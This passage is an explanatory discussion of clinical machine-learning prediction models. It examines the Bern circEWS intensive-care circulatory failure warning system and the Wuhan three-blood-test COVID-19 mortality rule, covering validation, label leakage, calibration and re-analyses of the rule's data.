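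SHAP can help find failures if it is used to explain the model's error instead of its prediction, which requires knowing the outcomes. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted the duration of hospital procedures, using data on 147,000 of them. They trained the model on the first year of data and monitored it over the next three. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap did not visibly change the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms rose immediately. The same method uncovered a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed. It also showed that a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had gradually gone from reducing the error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

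## The circulatory failure warning system from Bern

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues described the Bern warning system in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020 after a 2019 preprint. The system has two versions, circEWS and the smaller circEWS-lite, which estimate every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. The study used boosted trees and SHAP explanations, and included a test on patients from a second hospital.

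### The patients and the HiRID dataset

The intensive care department at Bern University Hospital has 60 beds and admits more than 6,500 patients a year. The group left out admissions before 2008, when the hospital was still changing the codes in a new record system. It also excluded children under 16, patients on full mechanical support of the circulation, and patients whose records lacked the data to determine whether the circulation had failed. That left 36,098 admissions between January 2008 and June 2016. According to the 2019 preprint, the median age was 66, half of the stays lasted less than a day, and about 6% of patients died. Circulatory failure occurred in 31% of admissions, with about four episodes in each, and an episode lasted a little over five hours on average.

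The group corrected mistakes in the routine records with automatic rules, so that the same rules could later run on live data. In 8% of admissions, some measurements had the wrong time, for example because someone had typed the wrong month. Staff had to mark each blood gas sample as arterial or venous, and many venous samples had the wrong label because the software defaulted to "arterial". The group also merged 710 variables into 209, partly to make the model less specific to Bern. For instance, they treated different dilutions of a drug as the same drug.

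The study also produced HiRID, a dataset that researchers elsewhere can use. Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, describe a release of almost 34,000 admissions with 681 variables, in which most bedside measurements appear every two minutes. To protect patients, they removed all free text, grouped age, height and weight into steps of five, and moved each admission to a random date between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the season and time of day but hides the real year, so outsiders can't repeat the group's tests on later patients. Applicants must complete a training course, sign an agreement and have their research question approved.

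Later studies have kept nearly the same definition of circulatory failure, but the warning period varies. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) keeps the eight-hour period, while *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) uses twelve hours.

### Filling the gaps between measurements

Monitors in Bern stored blood pressure every two minutes, but hours could pass between two laboratory results. The group divided each stay into five-minute steps and filled in missing values so that the model had a complete set at every step. Before the first measurement of a variable, the program entered a normal value. After a measurement, it carried the result forward for somewhat longer than the usual gap between measurements of that variable, then moved the value gradually towards the patient's recent median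 and held it there until the next result.

The model uses a normal lactate value for any patient who has never had a lactate test. How accurate this guess is depends on which patients a hospital usually tests.

### How the group defined the outcome

The group next decided whether the circulation had failed at each five-minute step. Each condition had to hold for at least 30 of the 45 minutes around the step, so a brief dip in pressure did not count. A step is labeled positive if failure begins within the next eight hours and negative otherwise. The system makes no predictions while the circulation is already failing, since a warning would come too late.

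Lactate was harder to handle than pressure because staff measure it much less often. According to the preprint, the program draws a straight line between two results if they are on the same side of 2 mmol/l or less than six hours apart. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 1 at 08:00 and 3 at 12:00. The line crosses the limit at 10:00, and if pressure is also low, failure counts as starting then, although nobody took blood at that time. If results on opposite sides of the limit are further apart, the program extends each by at most three hours and leaves the time between them blank. A normal result at the end of the series counts until the patient leaves, so the program treats someone with a single normal test on arrival as having normal lactate for the whole stay.

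These estimates use later results, which would cause label leakage if the model received the estimates as features. The group used them only to define the outcome and filled in the model's inputs separately, using only past values.

The rules still make the outcome depend on what staff do. The data show circulatory failure only if someone measured lactate and found it high. A patient whose circulation fails without this blood test never becomes a positive case, so a model that predicts this outcome is partly predicting that someone will order the test. When lactate is already raised, a doctor's decision to start a drug that supports the circulation is also enough for the rules to count an episode as starting.

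The group could not label every time point. Some points had no blood pressure or no usable lactate value nearby. At others, the patient had low pressure or was receiving circulatory drugs but had normal lactate, which the group treated as ambiguous. They left unlabelled points out of both training and testing. This is reasonable for a study, but a program at the bedside can't skip these periods.

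Many false alarms seem to arise in these periods. In the slides *Longitudinal early warning systems*, Gumbsch (2022), one of the study's joint first authors, reported that stable periods produced only about half an alarm per eight hours and concluded that most false alarms come from stretches that include unlabelled points. The published results are therefore more informative about patients whose state was clear than about patients on circulatory drugs with normal lactate, whom doctors would also want to watch closely.

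### From 5,278 features to two models

For each time point, the group calculated 5,278 features. The simplest are the current values and six fixed facts, such as age and whether the patient came in as an emergency. Most of the others summarise past values. When monitors record a variable often, as with heart rate, the program calculates its median, spread, minimum, maximum and trend over periods from 30 minutes to 12 hours. For laboratory tests done infrequently, the periods run from 16 hours to three days. Other features describe earlier instability, for example how much of the last 12 hours the patient spent with a MAP of 65 mmHg or less.

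The group also used shapelets, which are short pieces of a curve that help to distinguish two sets of patients. They cut pieces from the records of patients whose circulation was about to fail and kept a varied selection. Each feature is the distance between one of these pieces and the current patient's curve over the last four hours. A small distance means that the patient's lactate curve, for instance, resembles that of someone who later deteriorated.

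Filling in missing values hides when staff took measurements, so the group put this information back. For each vital sign and laboratory test, the model receives two direct indicators of measurement intensity: the time since the last real measurement and the share of time points so far that had one.

The group ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's contribution regardless of its direction. The full model, circEWS, uses the top 500 features, which come from 112 variables. For the compact model, circEWS-lite, the group took the 20 highest-ranking variables and kept those that also exist in MIMIC-III, the Boston database. This left 17 variables and 176 features. The availability of variables in the Boston data therefore influenced the model before the external test, but the Boston patients' outcomes did not.

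Both models are ensembles of boosted decision trees built with LightGBM. In the preprint, the full model has 142 trees with up to 128 leaves each, or up to about 18,000 leaves in total, and the compact model has 203 smaller trees. Boosting clearly outperformed logistic regression, a single tree and a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences. The neural network did no better than logistic regression, even though it received the same prepared features. Hyland and colleagues thought that deep learning might eventually outperform boosting with more data.

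The system raises an alarm when the model's score passes a threshold. It then stays silent for 30 minutes, because a patient in danger would otherwise trigger a new alarm every five minutes. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, the silence ends early so that the system can warn staff of a second episode.

### Results on later patients in Bern

The group tested the models on the most recently admitted patients, a form of temporal validation. This choice was justified, because splitting patients at random made performance look better than it was on later patients. For comparison, they trained a single decision tree on the latest values of lactate, MAP and the dose of circulatory drugs, the three variables that define circulatory failure.

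| Model | Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC per time point (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 features | 0.940 | 0.467 |
| Compact | 176 features | 0.939 | 0.454 |
| Baseline tree | 3 latest values | 0.883 | 0.254 |

The compact model performed almost as well with about 100 fewer variables, so other hospitals would need to collect far less data to use it. The baseline's AUROC of 0.883 shows that much of the task is easy. A patient with a lactate of 1.9 and falling blood pressure already nearly meets the definition of circulatory failure, and three numbers are enough to detect this.

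Hyland and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.63 for the alarms, compared with 0.467 for single time points. The figures differ because an episode counts as caught if one alarm sounds between eight hours and five minutes before it, whereas the time-point measure rewards a high score at each of the 96 steps in those eight hours. Staff need only one good warning, so the alarm measure is closer to what matters on the ward. Gumbsch illustrated the mismatch with an artificial "event oracle" that did badly on the time-point measure, which weights all positive steps equally.

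At the threshold the group chose, circEWS caught 90% of episodes, and about 30% of its alarms were correct. It raised 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or 1.2 a day. In a full 60-bed unit, that would be about 72 alarms a day, about 50 of them false. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each check takes. Because up to 16 correct alarms can precede a single episode, the share of patients with an alarm who later deteriorated may be quite different from the 30% of alarms that were correct.

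The system flagged 82% of episodes more than two hours ahead. In the preprint, the average time from first alarm to failure was 2 hours and 32 minutes, so although the model predicts failure up to eight hours ahead, staff would usually have between two and three hours to act. That may still be long enough to find a bleed or start treating an infection.

Gumbsch tried to explain what a difference in AUROC between circEWS and the baseline should mean to a clinician, using a method from equipment maintenance. It compares the cost of reacting to every alarm with the cost of ignoring the system and missing every episode, and finds how high the cost of a reaction can rise before the two are equal and the alarms stop being worthwhile. By this measure, circEWS was about three times as robust as the baseline tree and ten times as robust as MEWS, a simple severity score. The method leaves out the effect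 of repeated alarms on staff, and Gumbsch acknowledged that nobody can really quantify the costs.

Calibration was weaker. Gumbsch reports that the scores of circEWS-lite agreed poorly with how often failure followed, and that isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed rate without reversing the order of patients, improved the agreement. Judging by the training settings in the preprint, one likely cause is a LightGBM option that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, which tends to raise predicted risks. A hospital can still use a poorly calibrated score for an alarm by choosing a suitable threshold, but a doctor shouldn't read a score of 0.4 as a 40% risk.

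### Patients and periods with weaker results

Neurological patients, surgical and non-surgical, made up 29% of admissions and were the main exception to the good results. In the preprint, the system caught 76.6% of their episodes, compared with 91.2% in other patients. After brain or nerve surgery, only 8.1% of alarms were correct, compared with 30.0% for other patients.

The problem here may be the definition of circulatory failure. After a brain injury, doctors often use drugs to keep blood pressure above normal so that enough blood reaches the brain. Lactate may also rise because a small area of the brain lacks oxygen. Such a patient meets both parts of the definition even though the circulation as a whole is working. The group could not exclude patients with raised pressure targets because it could not identify them from the records.

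Precision was also lower in the least ill patients, at 19.7%, as expected where failure is rarer. Recall was a little lower for emergency admissions than for planned ones (88.2% and 93.6%). The system caught more than 95% of episodes in a patient's first eight hours in the unit but about 83% after the first day. Many of the early episodes probably follow major surgery and are easier to foresee, though the group did not test this explanation.

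To see how quickly a model becomes outdated, the group trained eight models, each on patients from a single year between 2008 and 2015, and tested them all on patients from 2016. Every training set had 2,366 patients, so size could not explain the differences in results. Models trained on more recent years did slightly better, but the trend in AUROC was weak (p = 0.051), and precision at a fixed recall showed no clear trend. Changes at the hospital over those eight years seem to have had little effect on performance, although moving a model to another hospital is a harder test.

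### What the SHAP ranking can explain

The variables ranked highest by SHAP were, in order, lactate, MAP, time since admission, age and heart rate. The group used this ranking to support its claim that the system is interpretable. The ranking is reassuring as a check for gross errors, since a model that gave lactate little weight would be suspect. But lactate and MAP define the outcome, so almost any competent model would rank them at the top. A doctor who is shown rising lactate and falling MAP as the reasons for an alarm learns little that isn't already in the chart.

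A doctor would like to know why the circulation is about to fail, because bleeding, infection and a weak heart can all produce the same pattern but need different treatment. SHAP values show only which measurements contributed to the score, so the doctor still has to diagnose the cause. In the preprint, the group left an in-depth analysis of feature importance to future work.

The preprint also ranks variables by how much they add to performance, which can be compared with the SHAP ranking. The group started with no variables and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUPRC per time point. Lactate alone brought it to 0.29, MAP added 0.109, and all the other variables together added about 0.05. Age and heart rate, fourth and fifth in the SHAP ranking, were eighteenth and seventeenth in this one, and adding heart rate did not improve the AUPRC.

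This comparison also bears on why circEWS beats the baseline tree. A model given the full histories of lactate and MAP reached about 0.40, whereas the tree reached 0.254 with the latest values of both and the drug doses. The two tests used different patients and settings, so the difference is only approximate, but it suggests that most of the gain came from boosting and from tracking lactate and pressure over time. In the published abstract, the group emphasises that the system integrates measurements from several organ systems, but these other measurements appear to have contributed much less.

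Shapelets also show that a feature can have a high SHAP value without being needed. Gumbsch reports that a lactate shapelet had the highest mean SHAP value of all features. But when the group removed every shapelet from the model, the AUPRC for alarms fell only from 0.637 to 0.632, because the trees could get nearly the same information from other lactate features. When features overlap this much, SHAP can correctly report which ones this particular model uses and still be a poor guide to which ones a model needs.

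The ranking was unstable lower down. INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, ranked twelfth, but its rank had a standard deviation of almost 35 places when the group repeated the analysis on five overlapping periods. Lactate's rank did not change. The top of the list is therefore reliable, but it largely follows from the definition of circulatory failure. The less obvious entries, which might have taught doctors something new, are the least reliable.

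One of those entries, non-opioid painkillers, ranked only nineteenth by SHAP value but was the third variable chosen in the stepwise test, ahead of every vital sign except MAP. These drugs might lower blood pressure in some patients, or their use might just indicate a type of patient or a routine in Bern. Neither ranking can separate these possibilities. The researchers could not find a matching variable in the Boston data, so they left the painkillers out of the compact model.

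### How much the model learns from measurement times

INR may have been important more because it reflected staff decisions than because it measured clotting, since the features that recorded when and how often staff measured it ranked above those based on the result. Measurement features were also among the important ones for 13 of the 20 top variables, including lactate and MAP. When the group removed all measurement-intensity features, the AUPRC for alarms fell from 0.637 to 0.606. This drop was small, about the same as the variation between test periods, but removing any other type of feature caused no larger drop.

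Even without these features, the filled-in values still show when staff took measurements. A lactate value that has stayed exactly the same for hours is an old one, and a sudden jump means that a new result has arrived. The fall of about 0.03 may therefore understate how much measurement times contribute to the model's performance. Most of that performance probably still comes from the values themselves, because a version given only the current value of each variable reached 0.541.

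Measurement times may be informative for two reasons. Experienced staff test more often when they expect trouble, so the timing of tests gives the model information about their judgement. The outcome also requires a lactate result, so frequent testing makes an episode more likely to appear in the data. Removing the measurement features does not address the second effect, because the outcome still requires a lactate result.

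An alarm that reflects staff's own concern about a patient is less useful to those staff. If it sounds because a nurse has just sent a third blood sample in two hours, the nurse already knows that something may be wrong, though a doctor elsewhere in the unit might still benefit. The greater risk is that staff start to rely on the system and test less often, which would weaken the signal. The group suggested in the preprint that more frequent lactate tests would probably improve the predictions. They might, but in a model trained on the old pattern, routine tests could be mistaken for a sign of concern.

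### The test on patients from Boston

The group externally validated only circEWS-lite, because the full model requires many variables that the Boston records in MIMIC-III lack. MIMIC-III contains patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and the preprint reports 9,040 patients in this test.

MAP was recorded about once an hour in the Boston data (MIMIC-III) and every two minutes in Bern. The group put the Boston data on the same five-minute grid as the Bern data, so about eleven of every twelve pressure values were filled in rather than measured. They kept the typical measurement gaps from Bern when filling in these values. With so few real measurements, features such as the spread of blood pressure over the last 30 minutes can't mean much.

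To remove the effect of Boston's lower prevalence on precision, the group multiplied the number of false alarms there by a correction factor:

$$s = \frac{1/p_{\text{Bern}} - 1}{1/p_{\text{Boston}} - 1}$$

Here p is the prevalence in each dataset. The numerator and denominator are the numbers of negative time points per positive one, about 31 in Bern and 55 in Boston, so s is about 0.57. In the earlier example of a score with 90% recall, the hospital with the lower prevalence had 1,620 correct alarms and about 6,600 false ones, a precision of 20%. Multiplying the false alarms by 0.57 reduces them to about 3,780 and raises precision to 30%, the same as in the hospital with the higher prevalence.

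The group calculated prevalence slightly differently for alarms, because silencing changes how many there are. It ran an alarm system with random scores on both datasets, using the same silencing rule, and took that system's AUPRC as the prevalence. Correcting for prevalence makes the comparison between hospitals fairer, but staff in Boston would still get the uncorrected precision. Lower prevalence can't explain any loss that remains after the correction.

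According to the preprint, the unchanged model performed only slightly worse in Boston than in Bern. The group also trained a new model on Boston patients alone. Overall, it did only slightly better than the Bern model, and at thresholds with high recall it did worse. The group suspected that the Boston data had too few usable time points (2.8 million, compared with 13 million in Bern) and that the readings were too far apart. Because the new model had these handicaps, the small gap doesn't show that the Bern model came close to the best possible result in Boston.

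The test can't show what caused the loss, because the records were coarser and the patients, drugs and testing habits also differed. Two of the drugs that ranked highly in Bern, levosimendan and theophylline, were not in use in Boston. The results on measurement times make local habits a plausible cause, but hourly pressure readings could cause as large a loss even if care were the same.

In the preprint, the group concluded that other units could use models developed on one hospital's data, although retraining would probably help. They also warned against treating the system as a fixed, universal score, and advised hospitals to keep checking its predictions and adjusting it to local practice. The warning deserves more weight than the claim that other units could use the models, which was tested at only one other hospital, with much coarser records. Hyland and colleagues mention this external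 test in the published paper's abstract, but not how much performance changed.

Training a local model instead requires a lot of detailed data. In the preprint, performance was still improving when the group used all of its training data, and it fell sharply with less than 5% of them, or roughly 1,600 admissions. Bern records that many admissions in about three months, but a small unit might need several years and may not store its measurements in enough detail. Such a unit might do better to test the Bern model on its own patients and recalibrate it.

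### From recorded data to the ward

Every result so far comes from records of patients whose doctors never received the alarms. The group argued in the preprint that precision would be higher in practice, because some apparent false alarms must have come before treatment that prevented a failure. This probably happened in some cases, but the records can't show how often.

ETH Zurich's *Circulatory failure is predictable* (2020), the press release for the study, described the benefits more confidently. It reported the 90% recall and the two-hour warning, and said that the method could cut the number of alarms by 90%, but left out the results from Boston. The figure for alarms comes from comparing circEWS with conventional alarms on past data. A hospital would see that reduction only if it turned off its existing alarms and relied on circEWS instead, which few would do without strong evidence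 of safety. If the old alarms stayed on, circEWS would add more. The release did say that the system was a prototype and needed clinical studies before routine use.

Some of those studies are now on trial registers. ETH Zurich's *Assessing organ failure risk predictions in ICU patients*, a study in Bern with about 690 planned participants, compares clinicians' predictions of organ failure with those of machine-learning models. It could help to show whether the models provide any information that the staff don't already have. ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* is a trial of a broader warning program, ICU Beacon, which covers respiratory as well as circulatory failure. Units within the Bern department will switch, in random order, between using the program and providing standard care alone. ETH Zurich plans to include 1,962 patients and finish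 in late 2027, but enrolment had not yet begun in February 2026.

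## The three-blood-test COVID-19 rule from Wuhan and re-analyses of its data

Unlike the Bern system, the Wuhan rule needs only three blood tests and no computer. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) that these tests predict a patient's death more than ten days in advance with over 90% accuracy. They also released their data, so other researchers could check how much of that accuracy came from the study's design.

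### The patients at Tongji Hospital

The first preprint, *Prediction of survival for severe Covid-19 patients with three clinical features*, appeared on 1 March 2020 and covered only severe cases. The second version, *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19*, followed on 17 March. It covered 404 patients, from moderately ill to critical, and described the method in detail. The published article has 485 patients, all from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. The group developed the rule on 375 of them and tested it on the other 110, who were later patients. Under the definitions used here, this is temporal validation, although the 110 are often called an external test set.

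The hospital's database held more than 3,000 patients, but most of their outcomes were not yet known, so the group could use only those who had already died or gone home. It also left out children, pregnant and breastfeeding women, and anyone with more than a fifth of their data missing. Of the 375 patients who remained, 46% had died. Yan and colleagues attributed this high death rate to Tongji hospital taking in most of the city's severe cases.

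That can't be the whole explanation. Some of the same researchers later analysed 1,479 Tongji patients admitted up to 8 March, of whom 17.4% had died. Treatment and admissions may have changed, but the early data probably also overrepresented deaths because many patients who would survive were still in hospital and had no recorded outcome.

### From 150 trees to one

The group began with more than 80 features, including symptoms, age and many laboratory results. It trained an XGBoost model of 150 trees, each at most four questions deep, and ranked the features by how often the trees used them. It then built new models with only the top feature, the top two, and so on, and stopped when another feature raised the F1 score by less than half a percentage point. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

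The rule needed only three features. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged cells. The lymphocyte percentage is the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes, and it often falls in severe COVID-19. High-sensitivity C-reactive protein (hs-CRP) is released by the liver during inflammation. LDH accounted for most of the performance, with an F1 score of 93.9% on its own in cross-validation. Adding the lymphocyte percentage raised the score to 96.4%, and adding hs-CRP as well raised it to 97.6%.

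Split counts are a crude way to rank features, and this procedure never tries the features ranked below the point where it stops. The choice of tests still looks fairly secure, because other methods gave similar lists. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients – alternative approach* (Gemmar, 2020) used a neural network that places similar patients near each other on a map, and compared the map of each blood test with the map of deaths. The same three tests matched best. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* (Karthikeyan, Garg and colleagues, 2021) ranked the features again using samples from every day of each stay. Neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, came first, followed by the original three.

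To get a rule that people could read, Yan and colleagues retrained XGBoost with the number of trees set to one and the penalties on complexity switched off. They used the 351 patients who had results for all three tests. The resulting tree asks up to three questions:

1. Is LDH above 365 U/l (units per litre)? If so, predict death.
2. If not, is hs-CRP below 41.2 mg/l? If so, predict survival.
3. If not, are more than 14.7% of the white blood cells lymphocytes? If so, predict survival, and otherwise predict death.

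Suppose a patient has an LDH of 320 U/l, an hs-CRP of 60 mg/l and 10% lymphocytes. LDH is below the first limit, so the doctor checks hs-CRP, which is too high for the rule to predict survival without the third test. The lymphocyte percentage is below 14.7%, so the rule predicts death. With 20% lymphocytes, it would predict survival. With an LDH of 370 U/l, it would predict death whatever the other two results were.

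The rule is fully readable, as Rudin recommended, but it gives only a yes-or-no prediction. *Do not forget interaction* (2020) objects that the first question treats an LDH of 364 U/l the same as one of 64 U/l, although the risks could be very different. Patients at 364 and 366 U/l may get opposite predictions, even though the difference is smaller than the normal variation between two blood samples.

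The limit of 365 U/l also depends on how the laboratory measures LDH, because different methods can give different numbers for the same blood. According to Karthikeyan and colleagues, Tongji used a method whose normal range for adults ends at 250 U/l, and excluded samples with burst red blood cells, which release LDH. A hospital would therefore have to compare its method with Tongji's before using the rule, a step that the rule's three questions don't include.

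In the second preprint, the single tree was right for 99% of the 245 patients used to train it and 95% of the 106 held out. The 95% figure is somewhat too high because the group tried several trees and chose the one that did best on held-out patients. The group's choice of blood samples is a larger problem and affects both figures.

### Training on the last blood sample

Most patients had blood taken several times during their stay, and Yan and colleagues trained and tested the tree on the last available sample from each patient. This sample often came from the final days of patients who died, when their organs were already failing, and often from shortly before discharge for survivors, when the infection was under control. The tree therefore learned to tell dying patients from recovered ones. A doctor deciding on the day of admission who needs intensive care has a harder task, because most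 patients are still between these two states.

In *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, Ferreira (2022) analysed the first and last samples separately. For each blood test, Ferreira divided the patients at the median result and compared the share of deaths in the two groups.

| Test and sample | Median | Deaths on the high-risk side | Deaths on the low-risk side |
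|---|---|---|---|
| LDH, first sample | 328 U/l | 73% | 9% |
| LDH, last sample | 261 U/l | 73% | 0% |
| hs-CRP, first sample | 51.9 mg/l | 73% | 7% |
| hs-CRP, last sample | 23.9 mg/l | 78% | 0% |
| Lymphocytes, first sample | 14.9% | 70% | 13% |
| Lymphocytes, last sample | 14.35% | 81% | 8% |

Among patients whose LDH was below the median in their first sample, 9% died. For hs-CRP, the figure was 7%. A triage rule might wrongly send patients who will die despite such low first results to an ordinary ward. By the last sample, these patients' results had worsened, so nobody who still had LDH or hs-CRP below the median died.

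The medians also fell between the first and last samples, as survivors recovered. When two groups are this far apart, many limits separate them almost equally well, so the exact position of the limit depends partly on chance. That position matters much more at admission, when more patients have results near the limit.

Researchers in New York measured the effect of such a design in a different setting. They used four years of admissions to one hospital to build two models that predict death within a year. For the first model, they worked backwards from each patient's death or last known contact to choose a single admission. For the second, they worked forwards and included admissions as they occurred, regardless of what happened later. The backward design kept 23,579 admissions and the forward design kept 92,148.

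In cross-validation the two models looked equally good, with AUROCs of 0.899 and 0.904. The researchers then applied both to the following year's admissions, which they had not filtered in either way. The backward model's AUROC fell to 0.832, while the forward model's fell only to 0.883. Their AUPRCs differed more, at 0.416 and 0.565 respectively. Some of the forward model's advantage came from training on almost four times as many admissions. But the backward model's own test had not revealed this weakness, because the researchers had chosen the test patients in the same artificial way. The Wuhan design is more extreme, since it looks back days from the outcome instead of about a year.

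### How close this comes to label leakage

Nobody on the ward knows that a blood sample will be a patient's last, so choosing that sample uses knowledge of the future, even though the LDH value was available at the time. This is a milder fault than strict label leakage, but the Wuhan data contain a little of that too. In the second preprint, Yan and colleagues noted that three patients' blood results arrived one or two days after death or discharge. Three patients out of several hundred can't have changed the accuracy much.

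*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far strict leakage can inflate a result. Its models predicted death in hospital using only diagnostic codes, the standard labels that hospitals assign to each stay for billing. The data covered about 180,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database MIMIC-III. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.973 and logistic regression 0.976, without blood tests or vital signs. Published models that had far more information about the same patients did worse.

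The codes with the most influence included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalise the codes only after the patient has left, so a doctor could not have used these predictions. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea also helped XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable.

According to the documentation of both MIMIC databases, the codes are assigned after discharge. Yet of 92 frequently cited studies that used these databases to predict something within the same stay, 37 included the codes as features. Internal validation does not detect such faults, including training a model on each patient's last sample. Testing the tree on 110 later patients at Tongji could not reveal this problem because the group used their last samples as well.

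### What "more than ten days in advance" means

The group also tested the tree on earlier samples. In the second preprint, about 90% of the tree's predictions were correct across all 1,751 complete samples from the 404 patients, which is somewhat lower than the figures for last samples. Most of these samples came from patients whose data had been used to train the tree, so this was not a test on new patients.

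To measure how early the tree could predict an outcome, the group worked back from each patient's death or discharge through the samples for as long as every prediction was correct. The average was about nine days for 377 patients and about 16 days for 26 severe patients whose data were not used in training. These averages depend heavily on how long people stayed. A survivor with good results throughout a three-week stay counts as three weeks in the average, even if doctors never thought the patient was in danger. The figure for someone who died three days after admission can't exceed three days.

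Karthikeyan and colleagues found another problem with how the published study reported accuracy over time. For each number of days, the study pooled all samples taken within that many days of the outcome. Suppose the rule gets 98 of 100 samples right in the last two days and 14 of 20 right on the tenth day before the outcome. The pooled accuracy within ten days is 112 out of 120, or 93%, although the accuracy on the tenth day is only 70%. The real data also had many more samples near the outcome than far from it.

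They report that the rule's F1 score was 0.97 one day before the outcome but only 0.68 17 days before it. Few patients had samples that early, so the 0.68 is uncertain, but a lower score is expected because the decision tree was trained on patients' last samples.

Karthikeyan and colleagues then built their own models on the same data, using samples from every day of each stay. They put all of a patient's samples in either the training data or the test data, so that the models were tested only on new patients. Their best model, a small neural network, used the three original tests plus neutrophils and age. They reported its accuracy for samples taken at most, at least and exactly a given number of days before the outcome. The "at least" figures are the strictest test of early warning, because they exclude later samples, which are easier to predict from. Accuracy was 95.7% for samples taken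 at least a week before the outcome and 88% for those taken at least 15 days before.

These results suggest that much of the information is present early and that a model trained on earlier samples can use it. However, they come from one hospital and only 71 test patients. The analysis also counts days back from the outcome, which a doctor on the ward can't do because the date of the outcome isn't yet known. The doctor knows only how long the patient has been in hospital.

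*An early warning tool for predicting mortality risk of COVID-19 patients* (2020) avoids this by using only what was known at admission. Its five-feature model reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the Tongji data, so a model can rank these patients well by risk of death without samples from the end of the stay. The result may still overstate the model's performance, because the data contain so many deaths and lack the patients who were still in hospital.

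The fixed rule has a more modest record. Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022), in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, applied it to 344 of the Wuhan patients and found an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.833 for age alone. The difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is a little unfair to the rule, because it gives only a yes or no, while age can rank patients in fine steps. When age was also converted to a yes-or-no prediction, the average of the accuracy among patients who died and the accuracy among survivors was 86.5% for the rule and 75.9% for age. Still, the rule does not use age, which is free and immediately available.

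### Analyses that count the time to death

A yes-or-no model treats a death on the second day the same as a death on the thirtieth. Time-to-event methods account for timing by comparing, day by day, how many of the patients still under observation die in each group. Ferreira applied them to the Tongji data. The main result is a hazard ratio, which is the rate of death in one group divided by the rate in another.

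Among patients with both high LDH and high hs-CRP, 87% died. The hazard ratio was 8.2 for LDH (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 29.5) and 3.9 for hs-CRP (1.4 to 10.7). Each test therefore added information beyond the other, but the intervals are so wide that the size of both effects is largely unknown. If one of the two results was low, age was decisive. In that group, 72% of the older patients died, and their hazard ratio was 7.0.

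The medians also differed sharply with age. For LDH, the median was 232.5 U/l in patients under 62 and 470 U/l in older patients. Of the older patients below their median, 60% died, compared with 36% of the younger patients above theirs. An LDH result near 365 U/l seems to indicate a very different risk of death at 40 than at 80, which is a good reason to doubt that one limit can serve everyone.

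Time-to-event methods are most useful when some patients have no outcome yet, because they can still use the days on which doctors observed those patients. The public data include only people who had already died or gone home, so Ferreira could not add back the patients left out of the original selection.

### Refitting the tree 1,000 times

Another group asked how much the tree depended on which patients were in the training set. They used the published data to repeat the last step 1,000 times. Each time, they drew a different random 70% of the 351 patients, fitted a single tree to the same three blood tests, and tried it on the 110 test patients.

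Predictions of survival hardly changed from one tree to the next, but predictions of death did:

| Measure for deaths | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The test set contained only 13 deaths, so one patient changes recall by almost eight percentage points. A recall of 0.62 means a tree correctly predicted 8 of the 13. Even in samples taken one day before the outcome, the trees missed 14% of deaths on average, and the worst tree missed a third. The critics concluded that the published performance was too optimistic and that the evidence for predicting deaths ten days ahead was too weak.

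Their experiment tests the procedure, not the published rule, whose three limits are fixed. That rule may be better than the average of the 1,000 trees. But the second preprint describes choosing the tree that scored best, and with 13 deaths it is hard to tell whether a tree scored well because it is better or by luck.

The precision was also low for a simpler reason, which is that a smaller share of the test patients died. Of the 351 training patients, 159 (45%) had died, compared with 13 of the 110 test patients (12%). The average recall of 0.86 and precision of 0.70 in the test set correspond to about 11 correct predictions of death and 5 false ones among the 97 survivors, a false-positive rate of about 5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision in the training group would have been about 0.94, so the lower share of deaths could explain most of the gap.

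In a hospital where 3% of COVID-19 patients die, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 35%, so roughly two of every three patients predicted to die would survive. The tree doesn't output a predicted risk, so the hospital couldn't recalibrate it to its own death rate.

### Models that give a probability

Several researchers replaced the tree with a model whose output rises gradually. Gemmar used fuzzy logic, in which a result can be partly "high" and partly "medium" instead of falling on one side of a limit. This model misclassified 3 of the 110 test patients, and most of its errors had scores close to the dividing line of 0.5, where a doctor would know to be careful. Gemmar also tried adding the change between a patient's last two samples. The model then made no errors on the training data, but only 79 test patients had enough samples. It identified 75% of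 the deaths in that group. Staff had not taken blood at regular intervals, so the data were poorly suited to studying trends.

*Do not forget interaction* uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted test results to give the log-odds of death. It also includes the products of two pairs of test results, so the effect of one result can depend on another. The model did better than the tree on the original study's measures of accuracy over time. Both alternatives used the same patients as the original study, and Gemmar also trained on the last samples, so they mainly address the problem of the sharp limits.

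The most direct answer came from the Wuhan researchers themselves. Later in 2020, many of the same team published a logistic score based on the same three blood tests:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{LDH} + b_2 \times \text{hs-CRP} + b_3 \times \text{lymphocyte percentage}$$

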